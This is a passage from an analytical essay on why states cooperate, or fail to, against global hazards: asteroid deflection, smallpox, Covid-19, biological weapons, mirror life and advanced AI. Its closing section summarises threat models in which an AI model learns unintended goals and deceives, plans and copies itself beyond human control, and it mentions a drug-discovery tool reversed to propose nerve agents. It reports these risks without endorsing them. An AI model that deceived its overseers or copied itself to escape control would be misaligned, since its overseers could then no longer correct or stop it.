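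But governments also lack a reason to spend money on a hazard that offers no prize. SMPAG's legal experts lost the funding for their coordinator in August 2024, and the group was still asking its members for help six months later, the week it discussed 2024 YR4.

The cooperation counts against the idea that rivalry alone prevents states from protecting humanity. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance, yet the two countries' agencies share asteroid data and sit in the same planning group. But this is weak evidence of what the two countries would do for humanity's sake, because neither had to give anything up. Deflecting an asteroid is also what Barrett calls a "single best effort", meaning that one country can do it alone.

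A real deflection would have tested the governments more. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, it could move the impact from one country to another. SMPAG's legal experts think the country that launched the spacecraft would ordinarily be liable for the damage, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A country just outside the original danger zone would have good reason to object to a mission its neighbours wanted.

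### China's planned test

China plans its own asteroid deflection test. In 2022 it announced a launch for 2025 or 2026 (Jones, 2022, *China is getting serious about planetary defense*). *China's First Asteroid Deflection Test Mission to Begin in Late 2027* (China in Space) reports that the launch is now due in December 2027, and that one spacecraft will hit the asteroid while another observes. China has not officially confirmed the target.

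*China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, describes a target about 30 metres wide and a collision at about 9 kilometres per second, about 50% faster than DART's. The researchers want to learn whether such an impact deflects a small asteroid or breaks it apart. Sun presents the test as closer to a real threat than DART was, and Asia Times interprets the mission as a sign of China's growing influence in space.

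Prestige is a small prize, and here, as with solar panels and batteries, it comes from dealing with the hazard.

### A remedy with military value

The technology for deflecting asteroids may be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in 1994 that anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect a harmless one towards it. This would be harder, but not many times harder. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could direct the asteroid 1991 OA at Earth in 2070.

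They thought even the survey would add to this danger. Once astronomers had catalogued most of the 2,000 or so kilometre-sized asteroids then thought to exist, a government might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it towards Earth.

Sagan and Ostro put the natural risk of a civilization-disrupting impact at about one in 5,000 per century, or 0.02%. If a deflection system removed this risk completely but had a 0.1% chance per century of being used to cause such an impact, the overall risk would be five times what it was before. Because they expected decades of warning, Sagan and Ostro recommended going ahead with the survey but developing deflection only when astronomers found a threatening object.

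That advice suits large asteroids better than small ones. 2024 YR4 would have given less than eight years' warning. In a 2021 exercise, astronomers discovered a fictional asteroid six months before impact, and SMPAG concluded that no mission could launch in time.

An asteroid would also make a poor weapon. It would take years to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and try to deflect it. One large enough to ruin civilization would ruin the attacker too, and a nuclear state already has a faster way to destroy an enemy's cities. Sagan and Ostro mostly feared a tyrant or fanatic who didn't care about surviving, rather than a government seeking an advantage. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* dismisses the danger, and it is hard to see what strategic prize such a weapon would offer.

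Nuclear explosives are different, because governments already value them for other reasons. Exploding one near an asteroid would vaporize part of its surface, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. Byers and Boley cite a 2007 report in which NASA judged this 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives it analysed. But the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans its members from setting off nuclear explosions in space, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans its members from stationing nuclear weapons there. The Security Council could authorize an exception, though any permanent member could veto it.

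A remedy can therefore have a strategic value that the hazard lacks, as vaccines sometimes do. Sagan and Ostro noticed that parts of the American defence establishment took up the idea of nuclear deflection just as the end of the Cold War was shrinking their budgets. In 1996, during negotiations on a total nuclear test ban, China asked to be allowed to keep conducting peaceful nuclear explosions, and its officials mentioned asteroids as one possible use. It dropped the demand later that year. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency in charge of American warheads was keeping some surplus nuclear components while officials considered using them against asteroids. Either government may have been sincere, but protecting the planet was also a convenient reason to keep nuclear options.

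Distrust of nuclear devices could also prevent their use when they are needed. In a 2019 exercise, experts had eight simulated years to stop an asteroid from hitting the Denver area. In the scenario, American, European, Russian, Chinese and Japanese agencies built six spacecraft to ram the asteroid, and three reached it. The collisions saved Denver, but one broke off a 60-metre fragment that was heading for New York. The participants had considered sending a nuclear device as a backup but could not settle the controversy over it in time, and the fragment destroyed the city.

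## Pandemics

No government wants a natural pandemic, just as none wants an asteroid strike. Some governments have sought pathogens as weapons, but an ordinary outbreak infects friends and enemies alike. However, deflecting an asteroid protects everyone in its path at once, while a dose of vaccine first protects the person who receives it, so somebody has to decide who gets it. This choice mattered little in the campaign against smallpox, when vaccine was cheap and plentiful, but it mattered a great deal during Covid-19.

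### How two rivals eradicated smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox everywhere. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. Zhdanov argued that one global campaign would cost less than vaccinating people in every country indefinitely, and he promised 25 million doses a year.

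The United States showed little interest in the smallpox campaign, according to Manela's history of it, *A Pox on Your Narrative*. It was paying for a WHO programme against malaria and wanted the Soviets to support that instead, but they suspected the malaria programme was a bid for influence in poorer countries. For several years the smallpox programme had at most $200,000 a year and a handful of staff.

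By 1965 the malaria programme was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a project for the United Nations' International Cooperation Year, and eradicating smallpox was inexpensive and uncontroversial. Many governments still doubted it was possible. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign, recalls that the World Health Assembly debated the plan for three days in 1966. It approved a budget of $2.4 million a year with two votes more than required.

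Manela and CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by an American think tank, describe what each superpower gave and gained.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Nearly 1.7 billion of about 2 billion doses | About $32 million and more than 100 technical staff |
| Practical gain | An end to imported cases | An end to routine vaccination |
| Political gain | A leading role in world health after years of absence | A better image during the Vietnam War |

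International donors spent $98 million on eradicating smallpox between 1967 and 1979, and the countries where it was still spreading spent another $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson as saying that most of those countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. CSIS estimates that the United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year to keep smallpox out, so it recovered its contribution in about two years. The Center for Global Development cites a much more generous calculation, that the United States saves the amount of its contribution every 26 days.

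Neither superpower became less safe when the other was protected from smallpox, and travellers could bring the disease into either country as long as it survived anywhere. The two governments competed for credit, but the WHO could take it on behalf of both, and Manela calls it a "neutral receptacle" for credit that neither side would have conceded to the other. It also helped that senior politicians paid little attention once they had approved the campaign. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be substandard, Henderson settled the matter quietly with Soviet officials.

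Rivalry even encouraged the two countries to contribute. One American official set aside "soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and defended health aid by arguing that disease and poverty bred communism. As with China's solar panels, a government pursuing its national interest helped reduce a danger to everyone.

But cooperation required little of either side. Henderson recalls that smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents a dose, and that by 1959 the Soviet Union was making 100 million doses a year. It could donate vaccine and still have enough for its own people.

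### National responses to Covid-19

Few dangers have led to such drastic measures as quickly as Covid-19. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and within two months governments had closed borders, schools and businesses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the virus a threat to all humanity. The pandemic was a catastrophe, but the WHO later estimated that it caused, directly or indirectly, about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, fewer than one for every 500 people.

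Governments accepted that the danger was urgent, but each mostly tried to protect its own population. By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic, according to the World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most of these measures covered medical supplies such as masks and ventilators, but some covered food and toilet paper. Only 13 of the organization's members, counting the European Union as one, had formally reported their new measures.

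Restrictions in force on medical goods peaked at 147 that month, according to IDOS (2021), a German research institute. Many were temporary, but more than 45 countries still had over 70 in force a year later, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports.

Trade rules allow a government to restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage. A large exporter of masks that does this has more at home for a while, but leaves fewer for countries that can't make their own. The World Trade Organization warned of a domino effect, in which countries that can no longer rely on imports close their own markets and make the goods themselves at a much higher price. Fear of a shortage can thus make it worse, much as fear of a rival keeps both states building in the two-state game.

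### The competition for vaccines

Rich countries ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work. By mid-August 2020 the United States had secured 800 million doses and the United Kingdom 340 million, according to *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*. That was more than two doses per person in the United States and about five in the United Kingdom. A study by Anthony So and Joshua Woo, reported in CSPI's *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, found that countries with 14% of the world's population had reserved 51% of the doses. Nearly a quarter of the world's people might have no access to a vaccine until at least 2022, according to the study, as reported by Medical Xpress (2020).

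Governments also kept doses that others had ordered. *"You Shall Not Pass" without a Jab* notes that Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, and that an American order of December 2020 put domestic use ahead of exports. India at first sent about 66 million doses to nearly 100 countries. It banned exports when a second wave of infections struck in April 2021, according to *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Policies in Italy, India, and South Africa*.

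India's ban hurt COVAX, the WHO and its partners' scheme to supply vaccines to every country. COVAX had expected an Indian company to provide most of its AstraZeneca doses. *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* also blames manufacturers, who served the most lucrative markets first. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO adviser, said "Show us the queue," complaining that manufacturers wouldn't say where COVAX stood among their customers.

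By mid-September 2021, health workers had given more than 5.8 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Scientific American reported that about 80% had gone to high- and upper-middle-income countries, which have roughly half the world's population, and under 0.5% to low-income countries. That left low-income countries with fewer than 29 million doses for roughly 700 million people. By 25 December, 57.4% of the world's population had received at least one dose, but only 8.3% in low-income countries had, according to *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*.

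Rich countries may have ordered so many vaccines to insure themselves against failed trials rather than out of greed. *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?* (Shao, 2024) points out that the vaccines lasted only three to six months, which made them unsuitable for hoarding. If a country orders enough for everyone from each of six companies, and each vaccine has an even chance of working, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one that works, but on average it ends up with three times what it needs. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* similarly argues that buyers overestimated the risk of failure and so bought too much.

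This explains the size of the orders better than it explains why each country bought separately. COVAX offered to spread the same risk across many countries. Several rich governments joined it but also signed their own contracts, which got them earlier deliveries. Countries can normally all benefit from a vaccine, but while factories can't meet demand, a dose that goes to one country isn't available to another.

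### The dispute over the virus's origin

Governments also argued over who was to blame. Many scientists think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect an accident at a laboratory there that studied related viruses. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Donald Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". Australia called for an independent inquiry the following month, and China soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially for unrelated reasons. According to CSIS, the United States accused the WHO of being too "China-centric" and temporarily halted its funding.

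The origin of Covid-19 is still uncertain. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June a WHO expert group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data it had requested. A government that expects its rivals to use such data against it has a reason to withhold the data, even though sharing them could help prevent the next pandemic.

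In this dispute each side treated the other as the threat, although neither was trying to possess the virus. This supports Buzan and Wæver's observation that states easily cast each other as threats, with or without a prize. But if the pandemic began in a laboratory, it was a by-product of research that a government valued, so the hazard was partly connected to a benefit.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

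The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO calls it legally binding, but it will take effect only after the assembly approves an annex, which would allow governments to sign it, and 60 of them ratify it. Members would then have to strengthen their efforts to prevent and detect outbreaks, and promote the transfer of technology to developing countries on mutually agreed terms. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

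The unfinished annex covers an exchange called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of a new pathogen to develop tests and vaccines, and the countries that supply them want a share of the products. Indonesia stopped sending most of its bird flu samples to the WHO in 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. A sample can therefore be worth controlling, but its value comes from the tests and vaccines scientists can make with it.

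Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make for a pandemic, as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of their production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that Article 12 puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing".

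Equal footing is hard to guarantee because countries share the pathogen before they receive any vaccines. Once a country has published a genetic sequence, anyone can copy it, and the country has nothing left to withhold if the vaccines don't arrive. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they gained access. The European Union and other industrialized countries replied that full obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system.

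Buder describes two competing designs from July 2026. The African countries' proposal would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they provide, and would impose binding obligations early. The European Union's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Both include binding contracts and give each sample a permanent identifier so that it can be traced.

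Both may overestimate the bargaining power of a sample. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that companies can often obtain the same pathogen elsewhere, and that tying benefits to data would obstruct research. He proposes that governments enforce benefit sharing when a company seeks permission to sell its product. That would give governments more leverage over manufacturers, but it would rely most on those with large markets, which usually have the best access to vaccines already.

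In May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators another year. When a new round opened in September, nearly all the regional blocs that spoke called for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). That round ended without consensus even on which pathogens the system should cover, although *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were optimistic that their positions were converging. The annex was still unfinished on 13 November, when members reaffirmed that they wanted it ready for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

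The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine manufacturers, has rejected the process. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect a year later. In the same order, he ended American participation in the negotiations and declared that the agreement would not bind the United States. The administration has instead sought access to pathogen samples through health deals with individual African countries. Such deals could weaken the bargaining position of countries that hope to trade samples for vaccines through the WHO. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government could restrict exports in an emergency despite those contracts.

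### When the remedy is scarce

Governments competed over the means of protection against Covid-19 because these were valuable and scarce, even though the virus itself offered no strategic advantage. This refutes the simplest version of the argument about prizes, that states cooperate against any danger that offers them nothing.

An advocate can answer that a prize makes failure more likely without being its only cause, and that competition eased as scarcity did. India resumed vaccine exports in late 2021, and during 2022 COVAX had more doses than countries were asking for. This answer is only partly convincing. *COVID-era Trade Policy Interventions Affecting Medical Goods* (Evenett, 2022) finds that some governments lifted their trade restrictions very slowly or not at all, and that some countries responded well early in the pandemic without restricting trade, so scarcity did not force every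 government to act the same way.

Competition for a remedy has different effects from competition for the source of a hazard. In the two-state game, each state that builds the technology makes a catastrophe more likely. Each government that paid for a Covid-19 vaccine made the world more likely to get one, and the first large vaccination campaigns began within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. The rivalry left poor countries waiting for vaccines, but it gave no government a reason to make the virus more dangerous or keep it circulating.

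Advocates of this argument have to distinguish competition for the power that comes from a hazard's source from competition for a scarce remedy. If anything valuable connected with a hazard counts as a prize, they can use the argument to explain every failure after the fact but not to predict any. A narrower version predicts that states will tend to create or keep a danger when its source brings them power, and that they will quarrel over who gets protection first when the remedy is scarce.

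Neither prediction accounts for the slow start against smallpox. The disease offered no strategic prize, and the Soviet Union had vaccine to spare, yet the WHO's campaign received almost no funding for seven years while well over a million people died of smallpox each year. Doubts that eradication would work and reluctance to pay for it were enough to hold the campaign back.

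## Biological weapons and mirror life

During the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing other diseases as weapons. A government that could choose when and where people fell ill might gain an advantage in war. In 1969 the American government decided this advantage was too small to be worth having. A few years later the Soviet government signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its programme.

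### The American review of 1969

The United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943, and by 1969 its stocks included over 200 pounds of anthrax. The public was turning against such programmes. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified record, traces the review to a request Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made in April 1969 because he expected more criticism.

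A top-secret summary by the National Security Council staff that October found "no clearly defined military utility" in lethal biological weapons. Their effects were hard to predict or confine, even within a large target area. Because infection takes time to cause illness, a retaliatory attack would take effect too late to achieve much. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant.

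The staff did take the danger of an attack seriously. They thought a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population, but that the United States probably couldn't tell who had done it, so its own stockpile would not help. The only defences they could suggest were public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. They set out four options.

| Option | Staff's assessment | Support among agencies |
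|---|---|---|
| Keep all biological weapons | Unacceptable political cost and no military gain to offset it | None, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only weapons that incapacitate | High political cost, with some possible use against a poorly equipped enemy | None, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research both attack and defence | High political cost and doubtful military value | None, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
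| Research defence only | Enough to meet the threat | All except the Joint Chiefs |

Biological weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been a colleague of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, explained that developing them could leave the United States worse off. The country already had a nuclear arsenal that few others could afford. If it perfected a cheap way to kill on the same scale, poorer countries could copy it, and the American lead would shrink.

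On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, warning publicly that they could cause global epidemics and that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". When his speechwriter William Safire asked him in private why the country shouldn't keep a few as a deterrent, Nixon replied, by Safire's account, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The day after the announcement, according to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much. Nixon appealed to the fate of mankind to explain a decision that his officials had already justified by national interest, so the case is poor evidence that such appeals change what states do.

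Kissinger's order implementing the decision limited future work to defence, although researchers could still study offensive techniques when defending against them required it. Nixon gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had disobeyed by keeping a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

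Nixon made none of this conditional on Soviet behaviour. His decision fits the two-state game without a prize. In 1946, by contrast, the United States had insisted that controls be in place before it gave up its atomic bombs.

The same review led to a different outcome for chemical weapons. The staff thought nerve gas could be useful on a battlefield and that the Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States to use it in Europe. Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept a stockpile for retaliation. The president, the rival and the year were the same, so rivalry alone cannot explain why he gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones. His advisers' estimates of military value can explain the difference, though the advisers also thought chemical weapons were easier to control.

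Those estimates were open to dispute. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. Field trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had infected test animals across large areas. The Joint Chiefs, who knew about these results, wanted to keep more of the programme than the other agencies did. Nixon's government gave up a working weapon because most of its officials could not think of a war in which they would want to use it.

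### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in the summer of 1969, separate from any ban on chemical ones. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Sears counted the convention as a successful macrosecuritization, but Belfield questioned its success.

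The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Inspection would have been difficult because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a laboratory can quickly produce a large stock from a small sample. The Soviet government also refused to let foreigners inspect sites on its territory.

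American officials accepted these gaps more easily because they put a low value on the weapon. The United States was destroying its stockpile anyway, so the treaty required it to give up nothing more, and a violation seemed unlikely to gain the Soviets much. The small prize made the agreement easy to reach but weakened the case for enforcing it. This trade-off was reasonable only if the Soviet Union valued the weapon as little as the United States did.

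### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in the 1920s. Within about two years of signing the convention, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Its scientists secretly developed weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

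Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and other diseases, including smallpox, which the Soviet Union had done much to eradicate. According to Alibek, the military saw a new opportunity after eradication, because countries stopped vaccinating and their populations lost their immunity, which made the virus more valuable as a weapon.

It is much less clear how Soviet leaders expected to use these weapons. Alibek described plans to fire them at American cities on long-range missiles in an all-out war, although the American staff had thought biological weapons would be redundant in such a war. Historians have found little evidence in the available Soviet records that political leaders had a worked-out military purpose. There is better evidence of how the programme won support. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded senior officials in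 the early 1970s that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new science could yield new weapons. Military money helped rebuild a field that Stalin's government had crippled by suppressing genetics, so part of the prize for the scientists was the chance to do the research.

Fear of the United States probably mattered too. Wampler lists reasons for the Soviets to suspect that the Americans had never ended their weapons programme, such as continued secret American research on defence and a retired general's claim in 1964 that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe. American intelligence may have strengthened that suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, has argued that double agents fed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing. If so, the United States helped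 to convince the Soviets that they were still in an arms race after it had dropped out.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson was among the Western scientists who found this plausible. He later led a team that investigated in Russia and reported in 1994 that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

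Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme far larger than British and American intelligence had suspected. It had continued under Gorbachev, even while he was discussing the abolition of nuclear weapons. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to offensive work and admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. The US State Department still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

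Both superpowers had huge nuclear arsenals, so the argument that biological weapons were redundant applied equally to each. Yet American officials judged the weapons nearly worthless, while Soviet officials invested in them for two decades. How valuable a strategic prize seems evidently depends on who judges it and who is allowed to take part in the decision. In Washington, most agencies outvoted the Joint Chiefs, and outside critics such as Meselson could argue in public. Soviet military officers and scientists made their case in secret, and almost nobody who might have objected knew the programme existed.

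The comparison is imperfect because the technology was changing. Nixon's advisers judged the weapons of 1969, while Ovchinnikov was promising ones that genetic engineering might produce. Biologists first joined pieces of DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, after the American review had ended. The advisers had based their verdict largely on the weapons' unreliability, so the prospect of more controllable weapons could have changed it.

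### Verification talks in 2026

The convention's members began negotiating a legally binding system of checks in the 1990s. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the result. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that inspections could detect cheating and feared that they would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information. By then biotechnology had become commercially valuable, so even a country that didn't want biological weapons had a reason to refuse inspections.

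Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to find ways of strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering an AI verification system (Fluegel, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical commentary on the specialist site The Trench, suggested that the speech might mark the end of more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

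The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block it. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and carried the talks into 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the talks. Agreement on verification is further off than that figure suggests, because the draft would only set up another group to discuss inspections. A compromise text listed broad topics for that group, such as prohibited activities, quantities of agents, and equipment. Delegates still disagreed about whether any arrangement could be legally binding, and the United States was among those that raised questions about the term. Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft in earlier sessions.

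The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", and warned that AI could greatly increase the threat. In August, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference had warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The members' next full reviews of the convention are due in 2027 and 2032.

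CBW Events argues that the convention deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but a treaty that cannot detect violations could also look successful because few governments want the weapons. Nixon's reasons for doing without them still apply to most governments.

### Mirror life

In December 2024 biologists warned about *mirror life*, which no army had asked for and nobody yet knew how to make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each basic building block. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. The main worry, as Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, is that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Immune defences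 recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Few natural predators could feed on them either, so mirror bacteria might spread through the environment and be impossible to remove.

Thirty-eight scientists signed the warning, which appeared in the journal *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the geneticist Craig Venter, immunologists, ecologists, and researchers working in China, India and Europe. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria or fund such work unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away.

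Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for research on mirror cells to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and scientists from both universities signed the warning. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists, who design new biological systems, discussed the goal with colleagues in other fields who knew more about immunity and ecology.

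The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria did give something up. Mirror-image drugs can last longer in the body than ordinary ones because natural enzymes have trouble breaking them down, and companies might have grown mirror bacteria in tanks to produce such drugs in bulk. Building a mirror cell would also have helped biologists understand how life works. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without any living organism, and the scientists wanted that research to continue. Medicine could therefore keep most of the benefit without the hazard, though some drugs would cost more to make.

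Institutions responded quickly, considering how far off the danger is. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings in 2025. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the signatories have pursued the discussion. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of its parts. None of these bodies can forbid the research. The Biological Weapons Convention would presumably cover mirror bacteria made as a weapon, but it permits peaceful work, and a company growing them to make drugs could claim that exemption.

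The signatories don't believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. An earlier case suggests that the modest benefits of mirror bacteria made scientists more willing to give them up. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the pause with safety rules. The technique promised new medicines and much new knowledge, and companies were using it within a few years. Scientists acted early and on their own initiative in both cases, but they proposed giving up the goal itself only in the mirror case.

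The difference in benefits is only one possible reason. The feared harm from mirror bacteria is also much worse, and whoever made them would be as exposed as everyone else. Nothing has tested the scientists' restraint so far, either. A laboratory that abandons a project at least ten years from success loses a grant or has to change direction, and no company or ministry had yet built anything on the work. The temptation will grow as the work becomes easier, particularly if somebody finds a more lucrative use.

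A government might also come to see mirror bacteria as a weapon. By the standards of the 1969 review they would be a terrible one, because nobody could confine them, but the Soviet programme suggests that other governments may not share that judgement. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the American research organization RAND, recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and calls secrecy both infeasible and destabilizing. It warns that an agreement confined to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. A government left out might reasonably wonder what the members were working on.

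## Artificial intelligence: the reward and the danger in the same systems

Mirror bacteria appealed to some scientists but attracted few investors, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, think this will probably end in human extinction. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody is spending tens of billions of dollars to create superviruses.

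Part of the attraction is economic. A country needs years to train more engineers, but it can copy software that does an engineer's work onto as many chips as it can buy and power. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a nation's power to depend increasingly on its supply of advanced chips (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

AI could also speed up research and bring new medicines, materials and machines sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

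Armed forces want AI to steer drones, find targets and plan operations. Intelligence agencies want it to sort through intercepted messages, hack into computers and break codes.

### What the warnings are about

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. People could lose control of it, somebody could use it to kill on a large scale, great powers could go to war over it, or a regime could use it to stay in power permanently. War and permanent tyranny would result from competition for the power AI promises, while loss of control and mass-casualty misuse come more directly from what the systems can do.

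People could lose control of an AI model because developers shape its goals only indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training. A model can score well and still have learned to pursue something its developers never wanted. If it could also plan, deceive and copy itself too well for people to stop it, they might never regain control. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if anyone soon builds *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. Most experts are less pessimistic, and the median estimate in the 2023 survey was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

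Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, described software that designed possible medicines and penalized toxic ones. In a small experiment, they made it reward toxicity instead, and it produced 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have to make the molecules, but the toxicity predictions the software needed to avoid poisons also allowed it to find them.

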